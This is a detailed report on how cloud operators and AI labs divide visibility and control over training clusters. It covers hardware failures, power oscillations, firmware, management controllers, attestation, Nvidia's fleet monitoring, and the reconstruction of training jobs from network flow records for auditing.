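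If the restart doesn't help, the lab opens a ticket. Google has a documented interface for this, where the customer names the machine, chooses a reason, such as slow performance, an unrecoverable chip error or silent data corruption (a chip that returns wrong answers without raising an error), and can add a description. According to Google Cloud's *Report faulty host*, processing the report takes 10 to 12 minutes, and then the repair begins. When the machine stops, Google's system discards the data on the machine's local disks. The repair usually takes 3 to 14 days. For some machine types, Google tries to move the customer to a healthy machine in the meantime.

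Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a similar system called Guest Health Reporting. SkillsMP's *azure-node-health-report*, a third-party guide based on Microsoft's documentation, lists 26 categories of report. Two are for requesting a reset or a reboot, and the other 24 take the machine out of service. The customer must name the physical server, and for a chip fault it can add the chip's serial number and a link to its logs. Azure replies with a status, such as that it has removed the machine for repair. Microsoft has also published health checks that can file these reports automatically.

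These interfaces are for rented cloud machines. A lab with a large dedicated cluster may have its own ticketing arrangement, as OpenAI does with CoreWeave, but the operator needs much the same information either way.

The operator's technician then swaps the part or sends the machine to its manufacturer. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* notes that some faults don't need the manufacturer, but *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found many that did. On Azure, Microsoft tries to have a spare part ready before it removes the faulty machine, and runs diagnostics on the machine before customers can use it again (Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*).

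After that the operator can declare the machine healthy, but on a lab-managed cluster the lab decides whether it rejoins a job. The lab has reasons to be stricter. The developers of BlueLM, a small language model, found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they exclude them from large training runs (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025)). The operator can also be the stricter one. On Crusoe's cloud, the software that manages a customer's programs can list a machine as running while Crusoe has marked it as unhealthy because of chip errors (Crusoe, *Instance Health*). So an operator's count of healthy machines and a lab's count of machines in use can differ even when neither company has made a mistake.

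### How often machines fail

Failures are routine in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that silent data corruption alone interrupted Meta's Llama 3 405B training run six times in a 54-day period. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

Salpekar and colleagues give more recent and more complete figures, from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the chips' memory was the largest single source, at 23%. The building caused hardly any, and only 2 of the 678 interruptions came from cooling. Silent data corruption caused 37, which engineers traced to seven servers in investigations that took from hours to days. In one case they noticed that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped to enormous values, and traced them to the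 server that held them, which no operator could have done without access to the model.

If each server held eight chips, Meta's rate would mean about nine interruptions a day on 32,000 chips and one every 50 minutes on 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, so either larger clusters fail more often than their size alone would predict or their servers hold fewer chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes.

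With a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to restart, the chips would do useful training only 44% of the time. Meta's newer method restarts only the affected group of chips and raises this to 80%. This difference matters to anyone who estimates the size of a training run from chip-hours, because one lab could get nearly twice as much training as another from the same number of chip-hours.

Roughly 0.2% to 2.3% of a cluster's machines may be out for repair at any one time. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and Google quotes repair times of 3 to 14 days. The estimate is rough because it combines two companies' numbers and assumes that IBM's rate is a share of machines, but it suggests that the operator's inventory is a good guide to the number of working machines.

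### Power swings

Synchronised training also causes a problem outside the data centre that no company can solve alone. All the chips in a large job compute and pause together, so the site's power draw rises and falls by many megawatts every few seconds or more often.

Power grids have natural frequencies, and repeated swings in power that match one of them can build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues measured the power of a large training job and found most of its variation between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines can resonate below about one cycle a second, and generators close to each other at about 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies from about 7 cycles a second upwards, and sustained vibration at those frequencies can damage them. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida, swinging by about 200 megawatts, set off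 oscillations in the grid that stopped only when the unit went offline. The oscillations did no serious harm, but the power draw of a very large training job could swing by more than 200 megawatts.

The utility knows which frequencies are dangerous in its area, and the lab knows the timing of its training program. The chip maker designs how a chip's power draw changes, and the operator is responsible for the equipment between the racks and the grid. Each available remedy is the responsibility of a different one of these companies.

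The lab can fill the pauses with throwaway calculations. Microsoft built a program called Firefly that checks each chip's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but used a lot of the servers' CPU capacity, and a fault in it could crash the training job. Cloud customers usually control their chips directly, so an operator generally can't run Firefly without the lab's help. Meta, which is both lab and operator, runs its own filler all the time and scales it back when it interferes with training. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, slows training by under 3% and, according to Ardestani and colleagues, eliminated the power swings on a very large cluster.

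Nvidia built another remedy for power swings into the GB200. Its settings limit how fast the chip's power can rise or fall and keep it above a minimum, even when the chip is idle. The lab can change these settings from inside the machine and the operator from outside. This is more reliable than filler software but also wastes energy. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by about 10.5%. The minimum cannot be set above 90%, and short peaks can reach 110%, so a 100-megawatt job could still swing by 20 megawatts, even if the utility allowed only 10.

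The operator can smooth out these power swings with energy storage in or near the racks, which charges while the chips pause and discharges while they compute. This wastes little energy and requires little from the lab. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply of this kind, which spreads each sudden drop over tens of seconds before it reaches the grid. Storage works less well at the start and end of a job, when power rises or falls by the full amount and stays there. Storage big enough to smooth those changes would be expensive and rarely needed.

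Choukse and colleagues recommend using the chip settings for starts and stops and rack storage for the rapid power swings in between. They also want a site-wide monitor that would slow the chips, or in the worst case disconnect circuits, if it detected power swings at a dangerous frequency. An operator running such a monitor would collect fast, continuous power data on the whole cluster. Under a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, the companies would have to agree on whether the operator could keep that data.

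### What the operator can vouch for

An operator can truthfully report, without information from the lab, how much electricity the equipment behind its own meters used in a given period and the highest load it reached. If the operator supplies the machines, it can also report how many it installed, of what model, and when it took each one out for repair. Errors arise when someone uses the electricity figures to estimate how many chips are in use.

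Idle chips are one source of error in estimating from power draw how many chips are working. Not counting other equipment, 10,000 H100s would draw 7 megawatts at full power, or 700 watts each. An idle H100 still draws about a fifth of its full power, or 140 watts, so all 10,000 would draw 1.4 megawatts while doing nothing. If they drew 4.2 megawatts, dividing by 700 watts would suggest that 6,000 chips were working. But 5,000 chips at full power and 5,000 idle would draw the same amount, as would all 10,000 at 60% power. At that reading, at most 5,000 chips could be at full power, but all 10,000 could be working.

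Shared meters cause a different kind of error. Meta's switchboards supply network equipment, storage and cooling as well as chips, so a reading at that level can rise in hot weather even if the chips use no more power. Where several customers share a building, the operator may also have to divide one reading between them, which makes each customer's figure partly an estimate.

Smoothing also changes the readings. With rack storage, the operator's upstream meters would show a steady load while the chips' own readings still rose and fell. Filler calculations and the chip's minimum power hide the pauses even in the chips' readings, and use electricity that does no training. Total power use can also fall for reasons unrelated to the lab's plans. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a project with Emerald AI and the cloud company Nebius in which AI sites reduce their power when the grid is under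 strain, while the most important jobs continue.

A careful operator would therefore report the measurement and what it includes, and leave the conversion to the reader. For example, it could report that the racks assigned to one lab used 56 gigawatt-hours in March, measured at the panels, including network and storage equipment but not the building's cooling. That is an average of about 75 megawatts. An auditor who knows that the racks hold H100s could use Meta's figure of 1.4 kilowatts each to work out that this is enough to run about 54,000 of them at full power all month. The auditor could then ask the lab what the chips were doing.

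## Firmware, hosts and remote management

An operator's power meters measure the machines from outside. On a lab-managed cluster, the operator usually also has a permanent connection to every server through its management controller, and chooses the server's firmware. On a lab-owned cluster, the lab normally has that connection and chooses the firmware.

Nvidia publishes the manuals for NICo (NCX Infra Controller), an open-source tool that operators use to prepare bare-metal servers, hand them to a customer, monitor them and clean them afterwards. Other operators may use different tools and settings, but the manuals give a good idea of what an operator can do at this layer.

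### The firmware in a server

A server runs several pieces of firmware, written by different companies. The maker of a device usually signs its firmware, which means attaching a code that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce. A device that checks signatures refuses any other version. The operator can therefore choose among the maker's versions but normally can't write its own. On a lab-managed cluster, the work usually divides like this:

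| Firmware | Who writes and signs it | Who installs updates | Who can check the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code (BIOS or UEFI), which loads the operating system | Server maker | Operator | Operator and lab |
| Management controller | Server maker | Operator | Operator |
| AI chips | Chip maker | Operator, or the lab if they agree | Operator and lab |
| Network cards | Card maker, often Nvidia | Operator | Operator, and the lab for cards its software controls |
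| Storage drives | Drive maker | Usually the operator, between customers | Operator and lab |

Each server maker numbers its firmware versions independently. Nvidia's *Overview* of NICo lists more than 30 types of machine, from makers such as Dell, Lenovo and HPE, with the versions Nvidia has tried on each. The operator chooses a baseline for its own site. According to Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo updates any server that doesn't meet the baseline and quarantines any it can't update. NICo also keeps a firmware inventory for each machine, so an operator can tell an auditor, without asking the lab, which start-up code a server runs.

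NICo updates a server's start-up code and management controller firmware only when the server is healthy and no customer is using it. This works well in a cloud where customers change often, but a lab that reserves a cluster for six years may hand back a machine only when it breaks. Some servers could therefore run old firmware for years unless the operator and the lab agree on update times.

In a NICo server, the main network card is a DPU (data processing unit), which has its own processors and operating system. The operator's software runs on the card throughout the rental, so even a "bare-metal" server can contain a small computer that the operator owns and controls. The operator can patch this software without taking the server away from the customer.

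### What the management controller shows

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor and its own connection to a separate management network. It works whenever the server has power, even if the main processors are off. The operator's software reaches it through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. Nvidia's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* lists the functions that NICo needs from the BMC, including controlling power, updating firmware and choosing what the server loads when it starts.

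If a server hangs, the operator logs in to its controller and sends a restart command. The operator holds the controller's password because NICo replaces the factory one when the server arrives. A forced restart acts directly on the hardware, without involving the customer's operating system. For a "graceful" restart, the controller first signals the operating system to shut down, which a hung system may fail to do.

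The operator's most powerful control at this layer is choosing what a server loads next. An operator could restart a server into its own software and read any disk that the lab had left unencrypted. NICo already restarts servers this way to clean them after a customer returns them. A restart in the middle of a contract would stop the lab's job, and the lab would very likely notice. Reading the disk would also breach terms like OpenAI's with CoreWeave.

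The controller also reads temperatures, fan speeds, leak detectors, serial numbers and whether the server is on. NICo collects the sensor readings every 60 seconds. On many AI servers, the controller can read each chip's power draw too. For 10,000 chips, one power reading a minute adds up to 14.4 million a day. OpenAI's contract may forbid CoreWeave to keep this kind of detailed record.

A chip at full power is equally hot whichever model it is training, and these readings contain no files, programs or model weights (parameters).

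The serial console is a partial exception. It carries the text that an operating system prints when it starts or crashes, and NICo saves every server's output in the operator's logging system. Most of it is of little interest, but a crash report can include the name of the program that was running, and a lab could easily forget that its operator keeps a copy. Under the OpenAI contract, such text is probably customer data, because OpenAI's software produced it. An auditor should ask whether the operator stores console output and for how long, and a lab should check what its systems print to the console.

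The lab cannot observe the operator in the same way. NICo blocks the customer's access to the management controller from inside the server and over the network, although the customer can still use the console through a separate service. A lab that suspects the operator restarted a machine or changed its settings has to ask for the operator's logs. NICo lets administrators submit controller changes for a colleague to review, which leaves a record, but each site decides how strictly to require this.

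### Three host designs

How much the operator can learn from inside a server depends mostly on whether it runs any software beneath the customer's.

Many cloud customers rent virtual machines. Software called a hypervisor creates these by dividing one physical server into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor allocates memory and processors, so whoever controls it can generally read what a customer's programs hold in memory, including a model's weights. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Liguori works for Amazon's cloud company, AWS, and is promoting its alternative, but the point about ordinary hypervisors isn't controversial.

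Bare metal removes the hypervisor. According to Nvidia's *Scope and Boundaries*, NICo delivers the customer's operating system, hands over the server once it starts to load that system, and runs nothing inside it while the customer has the machine. Nvidia's *Workload Isolation* rates bare metal as the best server-level separation available to a customer, partly because it greatly reduces the operator's access. But bare metal costs more to prepare and clean, so Nvidia suggests virtual machines for most needs.

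Oracle makes similar promises about its public cloud. Its documentation states that Oracle runs no software of its own on a rented bare-metal server, handles the virtual network outside it, and gives its staff no access to the server's memory or local disks while the customer is using it. OpenAI's contract for the Oracle-supplied cluster at Abilene is private and may differ. Whatever the contract, a bare-metal operator still has access to the management controller and the building.

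The third design moves the operator's functions to separate cards and restricts what the operator's staff can do with them. In AWS's version, the Nitro System, the customer's programs run on the server's main board, and Nitro cards handle networking, storage and management. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only link between the server and AWS's management systems, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The controller checks the server's firmware before it lets the main processors start. A security chip on the main board stops a bare-metal customer from changing that firmware. AWS writes and signs the cards' firmware, so it fills roles that a server maker, a card maker and an operator would otherwise divide.

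AWS staff can maintain a Nitro server only through a fixed set of commands. AWS logs these commands, and none of them returns customer data (AWS). Staff can still stop a server, even in bare-metal mode, because the Nitro Controller starts, stops and resets the machine through a private connection to its management controller (AWS, *Passive communications design*). AWS therefore knows which machines a customer rents and when they run.

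AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review these claims. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) examines seven of them, including the claims that no AWS employee can log in to a host and that AWS always logs the use of management commands. It finds no gap in the design that would undermine any of them. It also concludes that the worst a malicious insider could do would resemble a small hardware failure.

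The review is good evidence of what AWS designed but much weaker evidence of what it runs. Redford and Kuan relied mostly on interviews with Nitro engineers and documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing, and their scope excluded the cards, the firmware, the hypervisor and physical security. They couldn't confirm that the system AWS built matches the design, and they give no assurance that AWS won't later depart from its policy, by choice or under compulsion. The possibility of compulsion matters for oversight because, if the design works as described, a government can't get a lab's files by serving an order on an AWS engineer, but it might try to make AWS change the design.

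AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one part of the system. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart from each other and from AWS staff. AWS used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified in every possible case. The proofs cover the main steps in starting, running and ending a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS offers the component on servers with its own Graviton5 processors and plans to open the code and the proofs to outside reviewers. The proofs don't apply to bare-metal servers, which have no hypervisor.

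Confidential computing offers similar protection on virtual machines without a design like Nitro. The server's processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's hypervisor can't read. Some AWS machines with AMD processors do this, with a separate key for each virtual machine (AWS). Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips can extend the protected area to the chip. Data then stays encrypted on its way to the chip, and the chip blocks the hypervisor from reading the chip's memory. This mode also turns off the chip's performance counters, which some methods rely on to tell training from other work.

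| Host design | What the operator can learn from the host | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine, ordinary hypervisor | Almost anything in memory, if an administrator looks | Pause, copy or stop the machine |
| Bare metal | Sensor readings, firmware versions, console text | Restart the server, choose what it loads, replace parts |
| Nitro | Type of machine, running times, hardware health | Stop or restart the server through logged commands |
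| Virtual machine with confidential computing | Size, running times, power draw | Stop the machine |

Under three of these designs, the operator can therefore truthfully say it doesn't know what programs the lab runs. The bare-metal operator doesn't know because it doesn't look, while AWS and the operator of a confidential machine have built or bought something that prevents them from looking. An auditor should find out which reason applies, because a bare-metal operator could start looking if a law or a new contract required it.

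### Cleaning the firmware between customers

Firmware starts before the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove a hidden change to the firmware. A lab has to trust that neither the operator nor an earlier customer has altered the firmware on its machines, since that could expose the lab's models. The operator worries that a customer with full use of a server will change its firmware and leave the change behind.

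In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller and returned the server. When they rented the same server again, the change was still there. Whoever controls the management controller can restart the server, replace its firmware or disable it, whatever software the next customer installs. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on every management controller before passing a server to a new customer.

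Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes NICo's cleaning process, which erases the drives, checks that the server will clear its memory, removes the old network settings and compares the firmware versions with the site's baseline. Operators rewrite the firmware manually, and only if their own policy requires it. A version check alone would probably have missed Eclypsium's change, because altered firmware can still report the usual version number. Oracle's documentation describes the stricter approach of reinstalling firmware between customers. On AWS, the security chip is meant to stop customers from altering firmware.

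Cleaning a machine also destroys evidence, because nobody can then recover what the lab kept on the local drives. On a dedicated cluster, this happens when a machine leaves for repair and when the contract ends. The operator's sensor readings, console text and firmware inventory survive because the operator stores them elsewhere. An auditor who expects to need the lab's files has to get them before the lab returns the machines.

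### Attestation

Attestation is a stronger check than a version number because it covers the code itself. In a server, it relies on a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and works like this:

1. As the server starts, each program computes a digest of the next one before running it. A digest is a short code that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The TPM adds each digest to a running record. Software can add to this record but can't rewrite it until the server restarts.
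3. A verifier, usually a service that the operator runs, sends the TPM a random number that it uses only once.
4. The TPM signs the record together with the random number, using a key that stays inside the chip. The random number proves that the reply is not a copy of an old one.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the digests with the values it expects, and passes or fails the server.

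Operators often combine this with secure boot, which refuses to load software without a trusted signature. Nvidia recommends using both because, if someone steals a signing key, the record still shows what ran.

Nvidia's newer AI chips support firmware attestation. The chip signs measurements of its current state, and an Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds each firmware version (Nvidia). The operator can't forge the chip's signature because it traces back to Nvidia.

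Attestation would let a third-party auditor check some facts about a cluster without trusting the operator. Valid signatures from 10,000 different chips would prove that at least 10,000 genuine Nvidia chips exist and ran approved firmware when they replied. If the operator's inventory listed 12,000, the auditor would know to ask about the other 2,000, which could be broken, switched off or somewhere else. But attestation can't count chips that never reply, and it doesn't prove that the chips that did reply are in the same building.

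Attestation does not reveal what the lab was training. A verifier could extend the check to the lab's operating system and programs, and AWS offers its customers a way to prove to any outside party that a machine runs only trusted software. But the verifier has to know which digests (cryptographic hashes of the software) to expect. Nvidia can supply them for its chips, but only the lab knows those for its own programs. Without the lab's list, an outsider would learn only that some unknown program had started. If the lab agreed to run a monitoring program that a regulator had approved, the regulator would know its digest in advance and could use attestation to confirm that the lab's servers had loaded it.

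Many operators may make little use of attestation. NICo leaves it off by default. When an operator turns it on, NICo checks each server on arrival and between customers, but not continuously. On a cluster that one lab holds for years, most servers may have last been checked the week they arrived. An operator can also set the checks to a permissive mode, in which a server that fails can still be used. An operator's statement that it "uses attestation" therefore needs to include the date of the last checks and a list of failures.

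### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia offers software called Fleet Intelligence that checks its chips more often. Nvidia first announced it in December 2025 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, 2025) and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026 (Converge Digest).

Its main component is an agent, a small program that runs in the server's operating system. The agent reads the chips' power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors, as well as driver and firmware versions, and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. The service can also show where a chip is (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). It estimates the location from how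 long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and the estimate is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address (PC Guide, citing Reuters).

On a lab-managed cluster, the lab decides whether the agent runs. The software is optional, and installing it requires administrator rights on the server, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. The lab has those rights and can also use them to remove the agent. On an operator-managed cluster, the operator decides whether to install or remove the agent.

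That division may be changing. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, through version 1.9, mention a second, "out-of-band" collector that reports on the health of chip firmware. Out-of-band tools normally work through the management controller, so an operator could presumably run this one without the lab's help. The notes also describe separate alert rules for cloud companies and their customers, which suggests Nvidia expects both to use the service for the same machines.

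Fleet Intelligence checks each chip's integrity daily or on demand, a big improvement on checking only between customers. This attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so a cluster of H100s gets the monitoring but not the attestation. It also doesn't work on machines in confidential-computing mode (Nvidia), whose owners have to arrange attestation separately.

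Nvidia can observe a cluster that uses this service. It already sells the chips and signs their firmware, and the agent would also give it utilisation figures that CoreWeave, for example, may not be allowed to collect from OpenAI's machines. A regulator with authority over Nvidia could ask it for the data. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. IREN supplies Microsoft at Childress, but its use of the service doesn't mean the agent runs on the machines reserved for Microsoft.

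Users can also request an inventory report that Nvidia signs digitally. The signature would prove to an auditor that nobody had edited the report after Nvidia's service produced it, but not that the report was complete, because a lab or operator could leave some machines out of the service. The service can also automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set time, but it records each removal. An auditor should ask for those records with the report and compare both with the operator's own list of installed chips.

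## The network between the chips and the link to the internet

Records from the network between the chips can show which servers are working on the same job, because the chips in a training job exchange data at every step. Sensor readings and firmware versions don't show this, since they describe servers one at a time. On a lab-managed cluster the operator usually runs this network's switches, so it can learn a good deal about the lab's jobs without logging in to any of the machines.

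### Who runs each part of the network

To reach a chip in another server, data goes from the training program to a communication library, the software that organises exchanges among thousands of chips. The library passes it to a network card in the same server, which sends it by cable through one or more switches to a card in the receiving server. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba Cloud servers that each hold eight AI chips, eight network cards for the fabric between chips and a ninth for the general network.

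On a lab-managed cluster, control usually divides like this:

| Part | Who controls it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and cables | Operator | Operator, from switch logs; lab, by sending test messages |
| Fabric network cards | Operator installs the firmware; the lab's software configures and uses the cards | Lab; the operator can record traffic once it reaches a switch |
| Communication library | Lab | Lab |
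| Internet firewall | Lab for its own machines, operator for its own equipment | Whoever runs it, and anyone who receives its alerts |

The operator of a managed cluster may also choose its communication software. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) note in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* that managed AI platforms may tune communication in ways the customer can't influence, while customers who rent plain machines have to choose the communication library themselves.

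A newer network design also moves the choice of routes from the switches to the servers. Switches normally work out routes among themselves and recalculate them when a link fails. OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers have replaced this with a method called MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), which Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. The sending server's network card spreads each transfer over many paths, typically 128 to 256, and writes the list of switches each packet will pass through into the packet's address. The switches only follow fixed tables, which engineers set at installation and almost never change. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that path and tests it again later. On a lab-managed cluster, the cards take their settings from a file on the server, so the lab probably controls the routes even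 if the operator owns every switch.

According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), MRC runs at Oracle's site in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. While one recent model was training, engineers rebooted four switches without coordinating with the teams running the jobs. OpenAI refers to these engineers as "we", which doesn't make clear whether they worked for OpenAI, the company that hosts the cluster, or both. Several links between switches could fail every minute with no measurable effect on training. An auditor who compares an operator's list of network faults with a lab's list of interruptions should therefore expect most of the faults to have no match.

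MRC clusters also let the lab inspect a network that somebody else may run. Every server runs a program, Clustermapper, that sends test packets to the nearest switches and back, and to the next layer and back. Together, these programs test every link every millisecond. If the short trip works and the long one fails, the fault lies beyond the nearest switch. Araujo and colleagues trust these results more than the switches' own status reports, because some switches stopped forwarding packets but still reported that they were running normally.

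### What each company doesn't know

Most cloud customers, by contrast, don't know how the provider has wired the network, where it has placed their jobs or which links are congested. Canini and colleagues explain that providers withhold this information to protect their commercial position and to stay free to change their equipment. Withholding it affects performance because NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, chooses a pattern of exchange when a job starts, such as passing data around a ring or up and down a tree, and keeps it even if the network becomes congested a day later. The provider can see the congestion but doesn't know which pattern NCCL chose.

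Canini and colleagues propose that customers keep calling the same library functions while the provider's software chooses the communication pattern. They cite earlier work in which a similar arrangement made communication 2.4 times faster. Under their proposal, the provider would also see every exchange in a job as it happened, which may make a lab with secrets hesitate to accept it.

A lab with a dedicated cluster has fewer unknowns about the network, because no other customer's traffic competes with its own. OpenAI also helped design the layout of its networks. A dedicated cluster doesn't inform the operator in the same way. The lab still picks the library and runs the jobs, so the operator has to infer what is happening from the traffic.

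### Rebuilding a training job from flow records

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an operator can work out about customers' jobs. The team, from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, wanted to find out why customers' training jobs were slow. Huawei's engineers knew which machines each customer had rented, but not how many jobs the customer was running or which machines each job used. Most diagnostic tools need changes to the customer's code or settings. LLMPrism uses only a map of which chips sit in which server and the flow records that the network switches already kept. Here, those records also gave each transfer's duration and the switches it crossed.

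The method depends on how labs divide a model among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on different data, and the groups combine their corrections at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the chip that holds the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single calculation, which creates so much traffic that labs usually keep those chips inside one server.

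LLMPrism then works in four steps:

1. It groups the chips that exchange data. Every chip starts in a group of its own, and LLMPrism merges two groups whenever a record shows a transfer between them. Chips in different jobs have no reason to communicate, so each group should belong to one job.
2. It merges groups that cover exactly the same servers. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so one job can look like several. A job on 128 servers with eight chips each might appear as eight groups of 128 chips, one for each position in the server.
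3. It separates data-parallel from pipeline-parallel traffic. For each pair of chips, it finds the long gaps that separate one training step from the next and counts the different transfer sizes within each step. Pipeline transfers are small and all the same size, while data-parallel exchanges are large and split into transfers of various sizes.
4. It finds the step boundaries for each chip. Every step ends with a burst of data-parallel traffic, so the end of the burst marks the end of the step. LLMPrism treats the gaps between transfers as computing time.

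Step 3 includes a correction for lost or incomplete records. If chips A and B share data-parallel traffic, and so do B and C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. LLMPrism relabels any pair that breaks this rule. Without the correction, it labeled 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of records and 99.6% from ten minutes. Jiang and colleagues report that the correction raised the one-minute figure to 100%, measured on five jobs of 1,024 chips each.

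In a test of the grouping on an internal cluster of 2,880 chips, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the teams that owned the jobs confirmed the result. For a 1,024-chip job, LLMPrism's timeline differed by less than 0.3% from one recorded with an ordinary profiling tool.

LLMPrism helped engineers find slow parts of the network. In one case, it alerted them to a few switches whose data-parallel traffic had dropped to between 30 and 60 gigabits per second, while most carried it at 100 to 180.

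The description of the job is the more interesting result for an auditor. If the records showed 8,192 chips exchanging data throughout a 30-day month and finishing a step every ten seconds, the operator would know the size and length of the job, its 259,200 steps and any interruptions, without seeing the lab's code. It could probably estimate the size of the model too, since the amount of data that copies of the model exchange in each step grows with the number of parameters. Jiang and colleagues don't attempt this, and a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave would very likely forbid all of this analysis.

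An operator could see which chips were working together by storing only one minute of records per day, though it would miss any job that started and ended between samples.

### Where the method could fail

Huawei's platform served hundreds of internal users and partner companies, but the team couldn't check its results against outside customers' settings because of customer privacy. The accuracy figures come from internal jobs whose owners cooperated and weren't trying to hide anything. The largest test covered 2,880 chips, while a single training run can now use 75,000.

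The grouping rules can also produce errors on an honest cluster. Two separate jobs that share the same servers, with four chips each in every server, would satisfy the rule in step 2 and appear as one job. A single stray transfer between two jobs would merge them in step 1. Some network-testing tools send messages from server to server, so an operator would have to remove those messages from the records first. (Clustermapper avoids this problem because each server's test packets return to the server that sent them.)

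The fabric's flow records also miss more traffic as groups of tightly linked chips get larger. A job that fits in one eight-chip server produces no flow records, which hardly matters because such a job is tiny. But with groups of 72 chips, like Meta's, much more of a job's traffic can stay off the fabric, so Step 2 would have to compare these groups instead of servers. An operator that also runs the links inside the racks might be able to measure traffic there, but LLMPrism doesn't use such data.

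MRC would also complicate the records. It splits each transfer into many small pieces and sends them over hundreds of paths, so no single switch carries the whole transfer. The outer address on each packet identifies the switches along the route, and the receiving card's own address is in a second header inside. An operator that read the inner address and combined the records from all its switches should still be able to tell which servers were exchanging data, but the transfer sizes that LLMPrism uses in step 3 would be harder to recover.

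LLMPrism also assumes that every job is a training job. Checking this requires other evidence, such as chip counters or power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) studies chip counters, but it assumes that a cloud customer doesn't control the host's operating system. On a lab-managed cluster, the lab controls it.

### Locating a fault without the customer's code

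Alibaba Cloud had a related problem with jobs that crashed. In one cluster with thousands of servers, it counted 100 to 230 critical failures a week. When one chip fails, the chips waiting for it all report a communication timeout, so the network at first appears to be the cause. Dong and colleagues found that 71% of the failures that showed up across several machines were unrelated to the network.

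ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, handles such failures by monitoring the important parts of the training code. This works for a company training its own models, but Alibaba's customers regard their code as confidential, and Dong and colleagues expected most of them to refuse any tool that required changes to it. Alibaba therefore built Aegis, a diagnostic system that works without changing the customer's code.

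The first version of Aegis combined logs from servers, network cards, switches and the training job itself. If one server reported a serious fault, such as a missing chip, Aegis removed it and restarted the job. If only two servers reported errors, it removed both, because losing one healthy server did less harm than a longer investigation. If more servers reported errors, it checked whether the errors all involved one sender or receiver, and then tested the network. If these steps didn't find the fault, Alibaba took every server in the job offline and split them into smaller and smaller groups, each running a test model, until it found the faulty one.

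In one case at Alibaba, a job on 1,500 chips kept failing, although every smaller group of chips passed its test. The engineers had deliberately kept the test groups apart in the network, so hardly any test traffic crossed the upper layers of switches. One of those switches was silently dropping packets larger than one kilobyte. Alibaba's routine network test had missed the fault because its packets were only 64 bytes long. An operator can evidently report in good faith that its network is healthy when it is not.

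The second version of Aegis gets its information from the communication library. Common training software allows this library to be replaced, so Alibaba can supply its own edition without changing the customer's model. Alibaba's edition counts the group exchanges each chip has started, the individual transfers it has requested, and how many of those transfers have finished.

- If one chip has started fewer exchanges than the rest, it got stuck before communicating, so the fault is in its computing.
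- If all the chips started the exchange but one has unfinished transfers, the fault is in communication, and Aegis checks the network paths that those transfers used.

Alibaba can use these counts to identify which machine or path to remove, but not which company caused the fault. A chip can get stuck because Alibaba's hardware broke or because the customer's program has a bug, and the counts look the same either way. Dong and colleagues leave the cause to a later investigation, and report that many failures came from customers' model designs or misuse of the machines. Some faults came from neither company. For example, Alibaba traced one recurring slowdown to a bug in the network cards' firmware, which the cards' maker confirmed.

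With the new library, Aegis could diagnose nearly every failure while the job's machines stayed in service, up from 77%. The time chips sat idle during diagnosis fell by 91%, on top of a 71% fall after the first version. These figures come from Alibaba's own model-training team, because results for outside customers are confidential.

Alibaba also tests machines just before handing them over, because it can't freely run diagnostics on them afterwards. The tests take less than ten minutes and find problems in 1–2% of servers. They also give the operator a dated record of each server's condition at handover, which would help in a dispute over who broke a server.

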